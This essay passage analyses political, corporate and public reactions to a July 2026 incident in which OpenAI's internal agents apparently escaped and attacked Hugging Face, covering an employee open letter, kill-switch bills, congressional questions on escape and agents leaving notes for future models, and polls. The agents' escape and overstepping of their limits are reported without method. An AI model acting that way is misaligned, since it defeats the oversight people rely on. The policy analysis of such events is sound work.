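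On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A copy of the signatory list from that day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. By 2 August the statement had 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence (Willison, 2026).

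The letter attracted so many people partly because it asked for little. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, admired how its drafters separated preparing for a slowdown from demanding one now. The drafters also wrote of "pacing" instead of a pause or a shutdown, and did not spell out the threats to human existence that many of them had in mind. OpenAI supported the aim in a statement thezvi quotes, but placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

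Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language. He had also discussed the "need" to slow development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Some critics took such involvement as a sign that companies wanted rules that would shut out competitors, or wanted to make their products sound powerful. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) writes that he signed because he agreed with the statement, and that everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* credits two outside groups, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, with much of the work. Even if the signatories are sincere, their employers may be comfortable with the letter because it requires nothing of them.

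The letter is also weaker evidence of alarm about the breakout than its date suggests. It appeared a week after OpenAI's disclosure, but collecting over a thousand signatures from competing companies probably takes longer than a week. The attack may have brought in more signatures, and it made the letter more newsworthy.

Its signatories acknowledged that no company could realistically slow down alone. The newsletter Faster Please said the US government was unlikely to do much to delay AI, because of competition with China and political polarisation, and that companies were unlikely to act without it. OpenAI's two pauses show that a company will stop some of its work for a few weeks on its own, but not whether it would stop for long enough to lose its lead.

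### What Washington did

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, received a briefing on the attack, and members of Congress announced proposals within two days. Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. Rep. Ted Lieu's office emphasises in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) that officials could order a company to slow a dangerous system as well as shut it down. According to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026), six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits of the most powerful models, by auditors that the Commerce Department would accredit. Senator Mark Warner said the attack was precisely why the country needed his plan for the National Security Agency to test such models before their release.

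Warner's plan and the text of the Kill Switch Act predated OpenAI's announcement, so the breakout mainly gave their sponsors a good moment to present them.

Members of Congress also wrote to OpenAI. On 3 August, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked for a briefing, as House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026) announced. A week later, Representative Greg Casar and 28 other Democrats sent a much longer letter, which Rep. Casar's office (2026) published. It has 23 numbered questions, several of which bear directly on escape:

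- whether OpenAI knew that the model could move to other servers
- whether any model had left notes or code for later versions of itself to find
- which internal systems would let a compromised model influence the training or safety testing of a future one
- how often in the past year an internal agent had overstepped its limits, and how many of those cases OpenAI had disclosed

The Democrats' letter asked for answers by 24 August. OpenAI published a technical report two days later, which covered the timeline, the agents' motives and the missing monitors in detail. It did not include the exact instructions the agents had received, which the letter had also requested, or any information on whether weights were copied. A letter from members of Congress puts pressure on a company but, unlike a subpoena, doesn't oblige it to answer.

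When a reporter asked about the attack, President Trump said, "We're looking at controls," but added that he didn't want AI companies to fall behind China. "I don't want to restrict them from doing great work here," he said (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals if He's Looking at AI Controls*, 29 July). By late September, after OpenAI's second pause, he had stopped talking about controls and said that the US was not going to be "putting on brakes". Condon reported that Trump considered fears about AI overblown.

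Congress had many AI bills but had not scheduled a vote on any of them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, counted three in the Senate: Kennedy's kill switch bill, Josh Hawley's safety bill, and Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI than before, but Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus while the president remained opposed.

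Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until members had passed AI safeguards, CBS News reported on 14 September in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Two days later, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the window for action before the November elections was "essentially shut". By the end of the month, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the elections was about electricity bills, and News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) called it "relatively toothless".

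None of the safety bills had become law by early December. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the 2026 election. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) suggests that this could bring a federal AI standard and tougher oversight, and links the result to a $2.5 trillion fall in technology shares in the days after the election. But AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, so the result doesn't show what voters think about rogue agents. Trump can also veto any bill the new Congress passes.

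### China, Britain and Europe

In the week of OpenAI's second pause, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to share information on AI dangers. Axios reported that the two governments would start a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. If an unidentified agent attacked both countries, the channel would at least let each ask the other what it knew. The officials in RAND's exercise had wished for something like this once they learned that a rogue AI was behind the attack.

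The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke. The Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Neither government has promised to limit its own AI development.

On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The proposed compact would cover human oversight, independent checks, beneficial uses, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Disclosure would probably matter most for cases like the one in July, because Hugging Face announced the intrusion five days before OpenAI told the public whose agents were responsible. Business Quarter reported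 that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI law. A parliamentary committee had called for such a law in September.

The European Union already had binding rules, and the Commission gained the power to fine AI companies under them on 2 August. The timing was a coincidence, because legislators had set the date in 2024. The Commission could now fine a company over a similar attack if the rules cover unreleased models.

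### What Americans told pollsters

Three national polls came out within three weeks in the autumn. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that the public wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) and AP's report on an AP-NORC poll, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (8 October 2026), give more detailed figures.

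| Poll | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | How concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% |
| Quinnipiac | Whether people using AI to harm humanity, or autonomous agents doing harm, concerned them more | People 52%, agents 33% |
| Quinnipiac | What US companies should do about the pace of AI development, from four options | Stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47% |
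| Quinnipiac | Whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
| Quinnipiac | Whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives | Harm 53%, good 34% |
| AP-NORC | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

Concern is high, but showing that an event caused it requires asking the same question before and after the event. Quinnipiac asked about harm and good in daily life in a poll published on 30 March, nearly four months before OpenAI's disclosure, and again in September, when it described the answers as "little changed".

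This is evidence against a large shift in how Americans feel about AI, but only on that question. Someone could become much more afraid of rogue agents and still expect an AI model to be useful at work. A small shift would also be hard to detect, because if each poll had about a thousand respondents, as is typical, chance alone could easily produce a four-point difference between them.

Even a clear rise in concern would have been hard to attribute to the breakout. By September, several other companies had disclosed their own incidents, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a slowdown. Stanford researchers had used AI to create a synthetic virus. Data centres had become an issue in the midterm campaigns, and many people were worried about their jobs. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under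 human control, but about as many said the same of protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned *The Terminator* to the AP but said his main worry was self-driving trucks running day and night.

Polls show that the public supports politicians who want rules on AI. About three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, and two-thirds of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of it. Public support for rules had little effect before the election, probably because few people were choosing a candidate based on AI policy.

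Voluntary measures are also unlikely to satisfy the public. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and nearly all the measures that took effect after July depend on those leaders keeping their promises.

### How the predictions did

Most of the predictions concerned something worse than the July attack, so it could test only some of them.

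| Prediction | What happened by early December | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: no sign short of AGI will bring general agreement that it is time to act | AI companies' leaders called for a slowdown, and the US president refused one | Fits |
| Soares: a warning shot will not change the picture much | Companies tightened security and paused some work, but the US passed no law | Fits governments better than companies |
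| Shlegeris: a company with close rivals withdraws the model but can't get the industry to stop | OpenAI locked away its research model, paused other training for weeks and then resumed | Mostly fits |
| Amodei: he would support much stronger regulation given clearer evidence of imminent danger | He called for a slowdown and paused the general release of new models | Consistent with it |
| lc: a major disaster caused by a laboratory will substantially limit AI research | No such disaster | Untested |
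| Rosenberg and colleagues: learning whether AI can replicate and avoid shutdown will bring forecasters about 5% closer | No evaluator is known to have found that it can | Untested |

Yudkowsky's success is the least impressive, because somebody will nearly always disagree about what an event means. His account of why people fail to react is more useful. In the smoke-filled room experiment, each student stayed put because the others looked calm. "Pacing the Frontier" let more than a thousand people in the AI industry see that their colleagues were worried too, which is roughly what Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm was for. Nearly a quarter of the first signatories withheld their names, so some evidently still saw a risk in speaking out publicly.

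Shlegeris expected that a company would find it hard to stop using other models trained in the same way as the one it had caught. OpenAI did more than he expected, pausing training even on models that had shown no bad behavior. But the pause lasted only weeks, and some of its competitors kept training. A company that caught an agent planning to escape, as in his scenario, might react more strongly.

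Many experts had expected alarm to depend on visible harm. Governments did show little alarm after an attack in which nobody died and no pipeline closed. The companies were more alarmed than this would predict, perhaps because their staff could read the agents' reasoning and imagine what might come next without first seeing a disaster. The companies also had to consider customers, investors and possible lawsuits.

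One essay's prediction that an AI cyberattack would become an argument for more AI also came true. In the announcement explaining its first pause, OpenAI wrote that it expected models to do most security work soon, "including defending against other models". Trump similarly cited China as a reason not to slow down.

Repeated incidents seem to have made OpenAI more cautious, since it reacted more strongly to the milder breach in September than to the attack in July. Some feared that the public would instead get used to such news. Whether that happened is unclear, because nobody has yet polled the same people about rogue agents after each new case.
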